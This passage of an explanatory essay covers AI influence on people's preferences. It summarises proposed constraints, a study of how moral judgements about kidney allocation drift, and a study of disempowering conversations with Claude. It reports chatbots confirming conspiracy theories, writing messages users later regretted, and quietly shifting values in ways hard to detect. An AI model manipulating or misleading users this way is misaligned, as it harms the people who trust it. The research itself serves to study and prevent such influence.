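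Epistemic integrity would stop an AI from showing Bob conspiracy theories that it expected to increase his factual errors. It would also have stopped the rival company's chatbot from telling the Reids' aunt false stories. But Kanwal and Tran restrict it to factual error, so the tenant's assistant could still spend months making accurate remarks about heating bills without ever mentioning the pleasures of a spare room.

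Empowerment comes closest to Ammann's requirement that people be able to change course. While the assistant was unsure what the tenant wanted, it would have to keep the larger flat available to her. But once it had made her firmly content, it would be more certain of her preferences and have less reason to keep that option open.

Together the constraints block lies and large shifts, but they allow changes that are small, truthful and thorough. Kanwal and Tran don't present them as complete or uniquely correct. They leave open the limits, the distance measure and the baseline, and say that choosing these involves moral commitments as well as facts about people. The simplest way to repair reflective endorsement would be to consult the person's earlier preferences too, but if a person's earlier self could always veto a change, Oscar's parents could never have made him practise.

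### How much moral preferences change by themselves

To choose a baseline, designers need to know how much people's preferences change when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this for decisions about kidney transplants. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and the number of past violent crimes.

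The researchers planned five sessions of 60 comparisons for each participant, with up to three days between sessions. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions shuffled to make the pairs harder to remember. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

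On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who answered ten showings of a pair by tossing a coin would do so about 38% of the time. Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less steady when the features were more evenly divided.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often a person's models from different sessions predicted the same choice for new pairs of patients. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

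They then divided participants at the median on each of two measures, how steady their answers were and how steady their models were. Because they used medians, the group sizes don't show how common instability is. People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. People who were unsteady on both measures kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. An AI trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were steady on both.

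The data can't show which of these changes were legitimate. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, in which case an AI should give more weight to their earlier answers. But they may have been working out what mattered to them, and then the later answers should count for more. Both explanations predict the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that learning from choices alone can't distinguish them, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

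The participants were also laypeople making imaginary decisions over about two weeks, so the results provide little evidence about how values change over years. They do suggest that a small push from an AI would be hard to detect. If someone's answers to difficult questions already change one time in five, a few extra changes would not stand out, and an observer could not tell from her choices whether an assistant had caused them.

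### What users approve of at the time

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that users had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during a week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will give the user a false picture of reality, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values. A Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a check more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

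To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Among conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, those in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average, but those involving distorted value judgements or actions scored well below average.

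These figures don't prove that users prefer to be influenced. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The method also partly explains the low ratings for distorted actions, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret.

Most of that regret was about messages the AI had written or coached. In about 50 cases, users had sent such messages to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other false stories that the AI had confirmed. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still believed the stories and expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed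 anyone who changed their mind later.

Approval may also affect how companies train later models. The researchers tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which replies people will prefer. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the replies the preference model scored highest neither removed the disempowering ones nor made them much more common.

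The users who regretted their messages could still compare the words with what they would have said themselves. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs could no longer make that comparison, and they gave the chatbot good ratings. A standard based on later approval would therefore miss the influence that had succeeded completely, because it detects only influence that users come to reject.
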